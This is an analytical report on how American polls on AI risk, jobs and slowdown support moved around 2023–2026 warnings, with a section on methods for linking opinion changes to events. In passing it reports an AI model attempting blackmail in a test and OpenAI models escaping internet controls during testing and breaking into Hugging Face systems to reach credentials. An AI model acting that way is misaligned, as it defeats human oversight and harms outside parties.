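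A year later concern had fallen to 36 per cent, according to Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, written for the marketing publisher MarketingProfs. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 7 points. The fall fits Downs's account, in which public attention fades while the problem remains. It cannot confirm his claim that interest settles above its starting point, because YouGov has no figures from before the warnings of 2023. Changes in the polls' format probably account for little of the fall. The polls of 3 April and 20 November 2023 were short and covered all adults, while the 2025 surveys were longer and covered only citizens. But the second poll of April 2023 was also longer and limited to citizens, and its result matched the first.

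Concern then rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025. With the same design effect, the standard error of the change is 2.7 points, so the rise is just over two standard errors. It is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Several events in those months could have caused it. In April a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with an ending in which AI kills everyone. In May Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test, and Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, though mainly to argue against heavy regulation.

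Any single warning about extinction is a poor explanation for the rise in concern about it, because other worries about AI also rose in the same surveys (YouGov, 2025). Between March and June the share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, about dependence on technology from 45 to 50, about creativity from 44 to 49 and about people meeting face to face less often from 41 to 46. The share with little or no trust in AI's accuracy went from 43 to 50 per cent. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society had been climbing since December 2024, from 34 to 47 per cent. Since concern about extinction, deepfakes and meeting face to face less often all rose by about 5 points, people were probably becoming gloomier about AI in general. The June sample may also have happened to contain more gloomy people, which would raise all these figures at once.

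Gallup's series shows the same dip. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the share who thought AI did more harm than good at 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Pew found no dip, and the answers to its question moved by only 2 points between 2023 and 2025. Pew asks whether concern outweighs excitement, so a person could come to think AI less harmful and still feel no excitement about it. That may explain the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

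The answers to another YouGov question barely changed. When YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, about 17 per cent chose robots or AI in 2023 and 16 per cent did in August 2025. YouGov also asked how people feel about advances in AI. In March 2025, 47 per cent said they were concerned and 54 per cent said they were cautious, and both figures were the same in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey from late March and early April. Only scepticism changed much, falling from 44 to 38 per cent. Scepticism can mean doubting that AI is good for people or doubting that it works, and the second doubt was becoming harder to maintain.

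As with Pew's question, the total hides a change in who is worried. The gap between liberals and conservatives described earlier opened after 2023, when YouGov found 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives concerned about extinction. By 2026 the liberal figure had risen by 19 points and the conservative one had barely changed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70 per cent of Trump's voters saw AI as a threat, more than the public as a whole. Fear of AI therefore leaned slightly to the right in 2023, or to neither side, and is now more common among liberals. A Republican cue to relax can't fully explain this change, because conservatives did not become less worried about extinction, as Republicans had about AI in daily life.

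### Expectations about jobs

Warnings about jobs should have a more detectable effect on polls than warnings about extinction, because they are specific and people can check them against their own workplace. In an Axios interview published on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent.

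Quinnipiac had published a poll six weeks earlier in which 56 per cent of adults thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. When it asked again in March 2026, 70 per cent did. Over the same period, the share expecting no difference fell by 6 points, the share expecting more jobs fell by 6, and the share with no opinion fell by 2 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The 14-point rise is the largest in any of the job series, and sampling error cannot account for it.

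*More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, set the result beside a second warning from Amodei, who had written that January of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market. The report said that public fears "mirror" such warnings. The word does not claim that the warnings caused the fears, but readers may well take it that way.

The other series give a more mixed picture.

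| Pollster and question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: AI likely to reduce job opportunities | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University: workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 21%, April 2025 | 30%, March 2026 |
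| YouGov: workers concerned that AI may cost them their job or hours | 35%, July 2023 | 35%, June 2025 |

Some of these figures had little room to rise. Gallup found in both 2023 and 2024 that 75 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs within ten years, so warnings of job losses in 2025 mostly repeated what people already believed. Quinnipiac's starting point is probably lower because its question sets no time limit and offers "not much of a difference" as an answer.

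YouGov's surveys are the best placed to catch an immediate reaction, since one began a month after the Axios interview. It found 35 per cent of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours, within a point of the level since July 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry had fallen from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent. YouGov presented this as a shift in thinking, but a 17-point drop in ten months, while most other measures of opinion on AI were souring, suggests that the two surveys may have asked the question differently. Either way, the steady 35 per cent gives no sign that Amodei's warning had made workers more afraid for their own jobs within a month.

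The January 2026 warning does not show up in YouGov's results either. In mid-February, 63 per cent of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, not significantly different from the previous September (YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac's rise and YouGov's lack of change could both be right if most of the change came in the summer of 2025, between Quinnipiac's first poll and YouGov's September poll, or if YouGov's panellists, who spend more time online, had heard the news about jobs earlier than the people Quinnipiac reached by telephone.

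The pattern by age fits the warnings better. Amodei spoke of entry-level jobs, so younger people had most reason to take notice, and their expectations did change most. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose by 13 points in a year, to 75 per cent, while the share who expected more jobs fell from 14 to 5 per cent. Pew found a 12-point rise in two years among adults under 30 and a 5-point rise among those over 64. But young people were also the ones applying for entry-level jobs, so they could have noticed a change in their own job searches without hearing the warnings. Gallup also found a 9-point rise among people aged 45 to 59, who have little to do with entry-level work.

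People also became more familiar with AI between Quinnipiac's two polls, as the share who had used it to research something they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 per cent. Some of the rise in expectations of job loss may come from people who saw a chatbot quickly do work they are paid to do. Other employers gave warnings like Amodei's in the same period, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. The polls show that expectations of job loss rose between April 2025 and March 2026, but they can't separate the effect of Amodei's warning from the effects of Jassy's, news of layoffs and people's own use of chatbots.

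Quinnipiac found that 24 per cent of workers were concerned about losing their own jobs to AI in May 2023, just after the Senate hearing. After two years of warnings, the figure was 21 per cent in April 2025. It reached 30 per cent only in March 2026, by which time 70 per cent expected fewer jobs overall. People seem to accept that AI will take jobs well before they accept that it will take their own.

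### Changes that a series can miss

Polls that show no change across an event are good evidence against a large, lasting effect, but much weaker evidence against a short one. Suppose the hearing of May 2023 raised concern about extinction by 4 points and the effect halved every month. When YouGov asked again six months later, 4 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.06 of a point, would have been left, too little for any poll to detect. If the effect halved only once every six months, 2 points would have remained, still within the margin of error of most polls in the table. A lasting effect could also have been hidden by a wider decline in concern. If concern was already falling in 2023 as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off, the November figure might have been 41 per cent without the hearing and the statement. In that case, they would have raised the figure by 2 points even though it fell by 3 overall.

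Polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that questions like these can pick up changes in opinion within a few months. The Center surveyed a probability sample between 17 February and 20 March 2026, then surveyed most of the same people (1,241) again between 16 June and 19 July. In four months, opposition to building data centres near people's homes, which would raise their electricity bills, rose from 49 to 61 per cent, with increases among both Democrats and Republicans. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42 to 39 per cent, which is not a significant change.

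Because the Annenberg survey is a panel study, it can also show how individuals' answers changed. Following the same people makes the estimate of change more precise, since each person's general outlook cancels out. For the rise in opposition to data centres, the Annenberg Public Policy Center gave a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 17 points when it compared the two full samples and 9 to 16 when it used only the people it had interviewed twice. The correlation between people's March and June answers on AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people therefore gave noticeably different answers in June, some more hopeful and some less, and the changes nearly cancelled out.

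## Polls before and after the warnings of September 2026

The Annenberg panel finished its second round of interviews on 19 July 2026. Two days later OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's computers, and by mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower AI development. Several pollsters interviewed Americans during those weeks, and a few repeated earlier questions.

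### From the July break-in to the call for a slowdown

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported a break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did not know at the time who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, which it had been testing, had carried out the intrusion.

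OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account of the incident. OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and entered systems outside the company. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

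Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as writing on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it does what people intend. He also called the risk from existing models "low", which Nairobi Law Monthly reported near the top of its story.

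Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading labs since 2023, and suggested that support from current Anthropic employees helped set this one apart. Coxon also had an unusually strong claim to be speaking against his own interest, because he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. People were more suspicious of the post by Hubinger, who still worked for the company. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many saw it as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing.

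Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September, and *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported it that morning. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the Hugging Face incident. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quoted his worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet". Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

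Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then coordinate worldwide, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) also quoted his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so a reader of the whole essay would have encountered a large promise as well as a warning.

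Politicians did not divide strictly by party. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a bill in early September to ban the development of superintelligence. Blaze Media reported that Donald Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that America should lead the AI race. But Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, wanted federal action, and he and Sanders headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington on 15 September. Lawmakers took part, but it was not a congressional hearing, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. The polls of September and October therefore measure opinion after warnings from company staff and executives, and provide little evidence about the effect of testimony.

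The warnings also differed in content. Coxon described what his colleagues thought, Hubinger gave a probability, and Amodei argued for a policy. Hubinger's figure may not have sounded high to everyone. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, about half gave answers above 15 per cent. Those people could have learned from Hubinger that the danger was nearer than they had thought, but hardly that it was greater. Many others had answered about 1 per cent, and his figure was more than ten times that.

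### The two closest comparisons

Reuters/Ipsos came closest to measuring opinion before and after the warnings, because it asked about AI's impact on society in August and again between 17 and 20 September. The share who called the impact negative rose from 36 to 39 per cent, a change too small to rule out sampling error.

In March, 55 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In the poll released on 30 September, the figure was 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September poll was about as large, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. Weighting would widen that interval a little. The results are consistent with a small effect, but not with a jump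 like the one Pew recorded in 2023.

Averaging the rise of 3 points (standard error 1.94) and the fall of 2 points (standard error 1.88), with slightly more weight on the more precise result, gives a rise of about half a point, with an interval from a fall of 2 to a rise of 3. This average is rough because the two questions measure different things. Ipsos asks about society now, while Quinnipiac asks about the respondent's own daily life in the future. People usually expect AI to harm others more than themselves, so a warning about the fate of humanity could plausibly change the Ipsos answer but not the Quinnipiac one.

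The baselines differ too. Reuters/Ipsos polled in August, a month after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so the 36 per cent may already reflect any alarm the break-in caused. Quinnipiac's baseline is from March, before the disclosure, so its comparison covers the break-in, the September warnings and everything else that happened over those six months.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Events in between |
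|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | The warnings of September |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | The July break-in and the warnings |
| YouGov: liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 | Three years of news about AI |
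| YouGov: conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 | Three years of news about AI |
| Associated Press: Democrats highly concerned about AI and the environment | About half, 2025 | About two-thirds, September 2026 | A year of data-centre disputes and other news |

Lack of attention cannot explain why opinion moved so little. The Straits Times reported that 69 per cent of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Some had probably seen only a headline, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but few stories about a technology company reach even half that many adults.

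These figures give a rough idea of how persuasive the warnings were. In August, 64 per cent of adults did not call AI's impact negative. If 69 per cent of them followed the news, and nobody else changed their minds, a 3-point rise means that the news persuaded about 7 per cent of those who could still be persuaded:

0.03 ÷ (0.69 × 0.64) = 0.068.

At the top of the confidence interval, a rise of 7 points, the share persuaded would be about 16 per cent. At the bottom, the warnings would have persuaded nobody, or reassured slightly more people than they alarmed. The estimate is for net change, so it would also fit if 12 per cent of these listeners grew more negative and nearly half as many grew less negative.

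The change may be small partly because the Ipsos question is about AI's present impact. Hubinger had said that current models posed little risk, and Amodei's essay was about the next 6 to 12 months, so someone who believed both warnings could still tell Ipsos that AI was not yet harming society. Quinnipiac's question is about the future, but it concerns daily life, which few people would take to include extinction.

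Quinnipiac's new question on human survival was closer to what Coxon and Hubinger had said, and the headline of the release reported that 73 per cent were concerned. Quinnipiac had not asked the question before, so this figure is no better evidence of a change in opinion than the 61 per cent that Reuters published after the 2023 Senate hearing.

### Worry that was already growing

Americans had become more negative about AI well before Coxon resigned. In March, Quinnipiac reported that views of AI were souring as use increased. In Gallup's spring survey, 70 per cent of adults called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024, while the share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell.

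YouGov's question about AI's effects on society suggests that this souring was not steady. In June 2025, 47 per cent of respondents expected the effects to be negative. The share was the same when YouGov asked with The Economist between 6 and 9 March 2026, while 16 per cent expected positive effects and 27 per cent an equal mixture (YouGov, 2026). The big rise on this measure came in the first half of 2025, and the answers then stayed level for nine months while Quinnipiac recorded more people expecting AI to cut jobs. Comparing a poll from late 2024 with one from September 2026 would show a large increase in pessimism, but much of it came before Coxon joined Anthropic.

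The Associated Press poll on the environment illustrates the same problem. According to Common Dreams, the share of Democrats who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in the poll published on 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post. This rise is larger than any change that Reuters/Ipsos or Quinnipiac found from before the warnings to after them. But Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei were warning about losing control of AI, and the arguments all year over data centres, water and electricity better explain the rise in environmental concern.

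Concern about jobs is another comparison, since the September warnings were mostly about something else. In May, CBS News found that most Americans of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It polled again between 16 and 18 September and described fears about jobs as "long-standing". If those fears had jumped in September along with fears of extinction, the cause would more likely have been a general change in mood, or an unusually pessimistic sample, than what Coxon and Hubinger said.

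YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll taken between 18 and 21 September. Its headline is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's "little changed" nine days later, but both may be accurate. Quinnipiac asks people to weigh harm against good, while the YouGov poll asked how serious the risks of AI are. A woman who uses a chatbot every day may decide in September that the risks are very serious and still expect it to do her more good than harm. That would fit the research on dread, in which concern about a hazard can grow without much change in what people expect it to do to them. It would also mean that questions about the overall balance of harm and good are poor at detecting the effect of a warning.

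YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings and presented it as a look at where the public stood after them. The headline concerns AI's impact in general, a much wider subject than extinction, and a rise since an earlier survey could have begun months before the warnings. On 10 September YouGov also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question is closer to perceived likelihood than to concern, but respondents had to choose between two words, and people might disagree about whether a 2 per cent chance is realistic. If Hubinger's estimate persuaded someone to raise their own from 2 to 10 per cent, their answer might not change.

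Shortly before Hubinger's post, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Britons who grew more worried that week might also have been reacting to this report.

### Liberals, conservatives and what their leaders said

The largest change in any of these polls is a 19-point rise since 2023 in the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov, which reported the rise, found almost no change among conservatives. The rise is also the hardest change to connect with the September warnings, because YouGov had published the comparison by 15 September, so its interviews took place either before Coxon resigned or within a few days afterwards.

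If the interviews took place before the warnings, the split can't be a reaction to them. If they took place just after, the warnings may have raised the liberal figure somewhat, but the comparison still spans more than three years, and the parties already differed in early 2026. When YouGov asked in February and March about "a technology" ending the human race, 46 per cent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

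The figure for conservatives is more informative. Even if YouGov had interviewed everyone on 14 September, after Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had spoken, conservatives would have been no more concerned than in 2023. Any effect of the warnings on them must then have been small or made up for an earlier decline.

Liberals made up 27 per cent of the weighted May sample in CBS News/YouGov (2026), or 556 of 2,060 adults, so a 19-point rise among them adds about 5 points to the national figure (0.27 × 19). If moderates did not change, a poll that published only the total would show a modest rise, which readers could mistake for a small increase in worry across all groups.

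Zaller's model predicts that a gap between the parties will open when their leaders disagree. Trump rejected limits while Sanders demanded them, so supporters of each party heard a cue from a prominent figure on their side. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. But in March, the share telling Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI was already 21 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The questions are different and the margin of error on a party gap is about 8 points, so the 3-point difference between the two gaps is not meaningful. The disagreement between Trump and Sanders may have sustained an existing division, but there is no sign that it created one.

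Some of that division may have little to do with AI. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), Gallup reported that Democrats placed more importance than Republicans on most issues before the November elections. Supporters of the party out of power have reason to think many things are going badly. A Democrat who calls the risks of AI very serious may be judging AI, a country whose president she distrusts, or both.

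Other pollsters emphasised agreement between the parties. CBS found in September that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship, and Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that worries about AI crossed party lines. Conflicting messages from Bannon and Trump could help to explain this among Republicans. Agreement also depended on the question. In the Politico poll, the left and the right were equally likely to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 per cent on the left wanted to pause development, compared with 44 per cent on the right.

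### Support for slowing down

Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for a slowdown in AI development, and most Americans wanted one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent called slowing development a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause in developing more advanced models and 31 per cent wanted development to continue.

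Most people polled already supported a slowdown when most executives were silent on the subject. In April 2023 YouGov found between 57 and 69 per cent in favour of the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had proposed, depending on the poll and the wording. Politico's figure for 2026 is lower, but it does not show that support has fallen, because Politico asked a different sample a different question. The polls suggest that the chief executives were joining an existing majority.

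Some people support a slowdown without thinking that AI is doing harm now. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent of respondents approved of slowing down and 39 per cent called AI's impact negative, so at least 16 per cent approved without considering the impact negative. These people may be thinking about AI's future effects, as Amodei was. If the warnings influenced anyone, this group probably includes some of them, but Ipsos did not ask about a slowdown in August, so its polls cannot show whether support changed.

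Support for safety rules was too high to rise much. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent chose staying ahead, which was Trump's reason for rejecting limits.

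The executives who asked for a slowdown had little public trust when they asked. Quinnipiac found that 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had not much, 21 per cent had some and 3 per cent had a lot. It is therefore unlikely that most of the public backed a slowdown because chief executives recommended it. People may instead have backed it because they distrust the companies and want somebody else to set the pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents thought federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards.

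### AI as a voting issue

The warnings came eight weeks before the congressional elections of 3 November, which gave them an unusual chance to affect votes. In Gallup's report on voters' priorities, published on 29 October, seven weeks after Coxon's post, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest, and AI was not among the leading issues. This gives little support so far to Politico's interpretation of its September results as the beginning of a "tech-skeptical realignment of American politics".

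Before the warnings, few voters considered AI a top issue. In The Argument's poll from late May and early June, 6 per cent of registered voters put it among their top two issues. Gallup measured importance differently, so the two results can't be compared as before and after. Even if the warnings had doubled that share to 12 per cent, AI would still have ranked far below the economy or a war.

Voters' worries about AI could also affect the election without polls recording them as worries about AI. The Straits Times reported that data centres were putting pressure on politicians before the vote, partly because of their noise. According to Common Dreams, about 60 per cent of voters in each party supported limits on new ones. Annenberg had recorded a 12-point rise in opposition to nearby data centres between its two rounds of interviews, which were complete or nearly complete before OpenAI's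 July disclosure. Someone who votes against a candidate because a data centre has raised her electricity bill would probably tell Gallup that her main issue is the economy.

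## Methods for tying a change in opinion to one event

The polls of September 2026 compared answers from before the warnings with answers from after them. To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster would also need to know how worried people would have been in late September if Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had said nothing. Researchers call this missing figure the counterfactual. Treating the difference between the two polls as the effect of the warnings assumes that opinion would not have changed without them.

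Researchers can seldom safely assume that an event caused the whole difference between polls taken before and after it. The difference combines any effect of the event with the effects of everything else that happened in between, any drift that had already begun, differences in who answered, and sampling error. A significance test accounts only for sampling error, so polls taken before and after a hearing can differ significantly even if the hearing changed nobody's mind.

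The longer the gap between two surveys, the harder it is to tie a change in opinion to one event. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023 whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, such as picking out fake news or releasing prisoners. Averaged across the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18 to 26 per cent. ChatGPT's release, the pause letter, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement all fell in the 17 months between the surveys, so the data can show only that the change was "associated with" the AI boom, as Baumann and colleagues put it. They had also told respondents to disregard "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", so the survey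 is a poor measure of how people respond to warnings about extinction.

A very short gap between surveys leaves less room for other causes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees' median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent over one evening at Harvard. Outside news can hardly have affected the result, but people who attend a talk on human extinction are not typical of the public, and some may have answered to please the speaker.

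### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses many earlier readings instead of one. The analyst fits a line to the readings before the event, extends it, and compares the later readings with it:

concern = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − T).

Here t is time, T is the date of the event, and "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The existing trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and any change in the slope is d. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important happened at T. It also needs enough readings before T to show how much opinion normally varies. Pew's series has only two readings before the 2023 jump, and a line through two points fits perfectly however noisy they are.

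*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), which Jones has kept up to date, describes a much denser series. Since 18 April 2024 his software has asked 11 Americans a day, all volunteers from Prolific, whether they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 respondents. The best-fitting pair of straight lines has support rising by 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025, then falling by 0.98 points a year.

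The date of the turn has a standard error of 19 days, so it could plausibly lie between about 12 March and 25 May. Those ten weeks include the same events that might explain the rise in YouGov's extinction figure that spring. Opinion probably soured, but neither series can show which event, if any, was responsible. Jones called the analysis speculative and did not tie the turn to any event. Fitting two straight lines will produce a turning date even if opinion changed course gradually.

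When a reviewer asked Jones to justify the size of his daily sample, he said he was paying for it himself. The small sample makes his estimates imprecise. His published comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With about 330 people in the 30 days before the hearing of 8 May 2025 and about 330 in the 30 days after, the survey could reliably detect only a change of about 0.36 points or more. That is as much as support fell in four months of the later decline.

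### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences analysis compares people the event reached with people it did not. If concern rises by 5 points among people who saw the news and by 2 points among people who did not, the estimated effect of the news is 3 points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which researchers call parallel trends, and that the event did not reach the comparison group.

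Few people miss a big warning about AI, so an unexposed comparison group is hard to find. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined conversations with AI just before and just after the Associated Press called a US election, using people outside the United States for comparison. It found that the result changed how the American public used AI for politics. Foreigners are a reasonable comparison group for an American election because they don't vote in it, but they are a poor one for a warning of human extinction, which concerns them just as much. If the same warning raised concern by 4 points in the United States and 3 in Britain, the method would report an effect of 1 point. Britain might work better for a question about regulation, since a US licensing agency would not be a British one.

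Comparing people within one country by how much they have heard about AI is no more reliable. In Pew's polls of 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 16 points among Americans who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little, so a researcher using this method would conclude that hearing more lowered concern by 3 points. That conclusion would be unsound because both groups had lived through the same alarming months.

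The method is better at showing that an event affected two groups differently. In Jones's survey, Republicans' support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggested that people may like a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge. Since everyone lived through the election, the comparison can't show how either party's supporters would have felt without it.

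Pollsters could also compare answers across questions instead of across people. If YouGov repeated its question about nine possible causes of extinction after a warning, and concern about AI rose while concern about asteroids and pandemics did not, a general rise in pessimism would be an unlikely explanation.

### Panel studies

How much precision a panel study gains depends on how closely people's answers match their earlier ones. If n people answer twice and their two answers have a correlation of r, the standard error of the change in a share p is roughly

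√[2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n].

The correlation between people's answers in two survey waves, r, is zero when each wave uses a separate sample. In the 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points between the two full samples (95 per cent interval −2.1 to +7.2) and by 3.4 points among people interviewed both times (−0.3 to +7.1). Across the measures Annenberg compared, interviewing the same people twice made the intervals roughly a quarter narrower, which implies an r of about 0.4.

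Even a precise estimate of the change doesn't show what opinion would have been without the event, because anything else that happened between the interviews could have caused it. People also drop out of panels. Annenberg kept 93 per cent of its respondents over four months, but a Dutch panel that began with 2,216 people had 1,128 left by its fifth wave.

That panel is the closest thing to a panel study of the events of 2023. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, asked its members about ChatGPT in January–February, March–April, July–August and September–October. The Senate hearing and the extinction statement fell between the second and third waves. For each wave, the researchers estimated each person's exposure to ChatGPT news from how often that person read each of 17 print and online outlets and what those outlets had published in the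 previous four weeks.

News exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not heard of it, the model predicted that 54 per cent of people with high exposure would learn of it by the next wave, compared with 45 per cent of those with low exposure. But exposure had no significant effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to change society, or on whether they expected the change to be good. Over the year, the panel came to expect a smaller and slightly better influence.

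These results fit McCombs and Shaw's view that news mainly affects what people think about. They are weaker evidence about the hearing. The four weeks before the July–August wave don't reach back to May, so Dubèl and colleagues would have missed any effect that faded within a month or two, and a question about ChatGPT may not detect fear of extinction.

### Events that fall in the middle of a survey

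When news breaks while a pollster is still interviewing, the people who answered before it can serve as a comparison group for those who answered after it, with the same pollster and the same questions. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández set out the assumptions behind this approach in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. Political scientists have used the approach to study terrorist attacks, scandals and protests.

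Comparing people interviewed before and after an event first requires assuming that the timing of each interview is as good as random, which is called ignorability. It often isn't, because people who are easy to reach answer early. In 18 of 21 countries examined in the European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later. Geography can also bias the comparison. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a University of California thesis, argues that when interviewers work through a country region by region, the people interviewed before and after the event may come from different places.

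They also assume that only the event made the later answers different, which they call excludability. A trend already under way breaks this assumption, as does other news on the same day, such as Musk's remark to CNBC on the day Altman testified. In September 2026 three prominent warnings came within five days, so a survey running that week could at best have measured their combined effect. Reactions to an event cause the same problem. A survey under way when Amodei's essay came out would have measured the effect of the essay together with that of Trump's rejection of limits on AI.

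Muñoz and colleagues proposed checks for both assumptions and counted how many of 44 published studies had run each one.

| Assumption | Check | Reassuring result | Studies, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing as good as random | Compare the age, education, region and so on of early and late respondents | No real differences | 33 |
| Timing as good as random | Keep only interviews close to the event | The effect remains | 17 |
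| Timing as good as random | Compare refusals and skipped questions before and after | No change | 8 |
| Nothing else changed | Test a question the event should not affect | No change | 13 |
| Nothing else changed | Look for a trend before the event | No trend | 11 |
| Nothing else changed | Test the same dates in another year, or a place the event did not affect | No change | 9 |
| Nothing else changed | Pretend the event happened earlier | No "effect" | 6 |

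One study compared people interviewed before and after the January 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, which happened in the middle of a four-month survey. Those interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but they were also younger, better educated and less likely to support the governing party. Keeping only interviews within 20 days of the attack removed most of these differences and cut the sample from 1,867 people to about 300. After the researchers reweighted these respondents to make the two groups alike, the estimated increase was 1.07 points.

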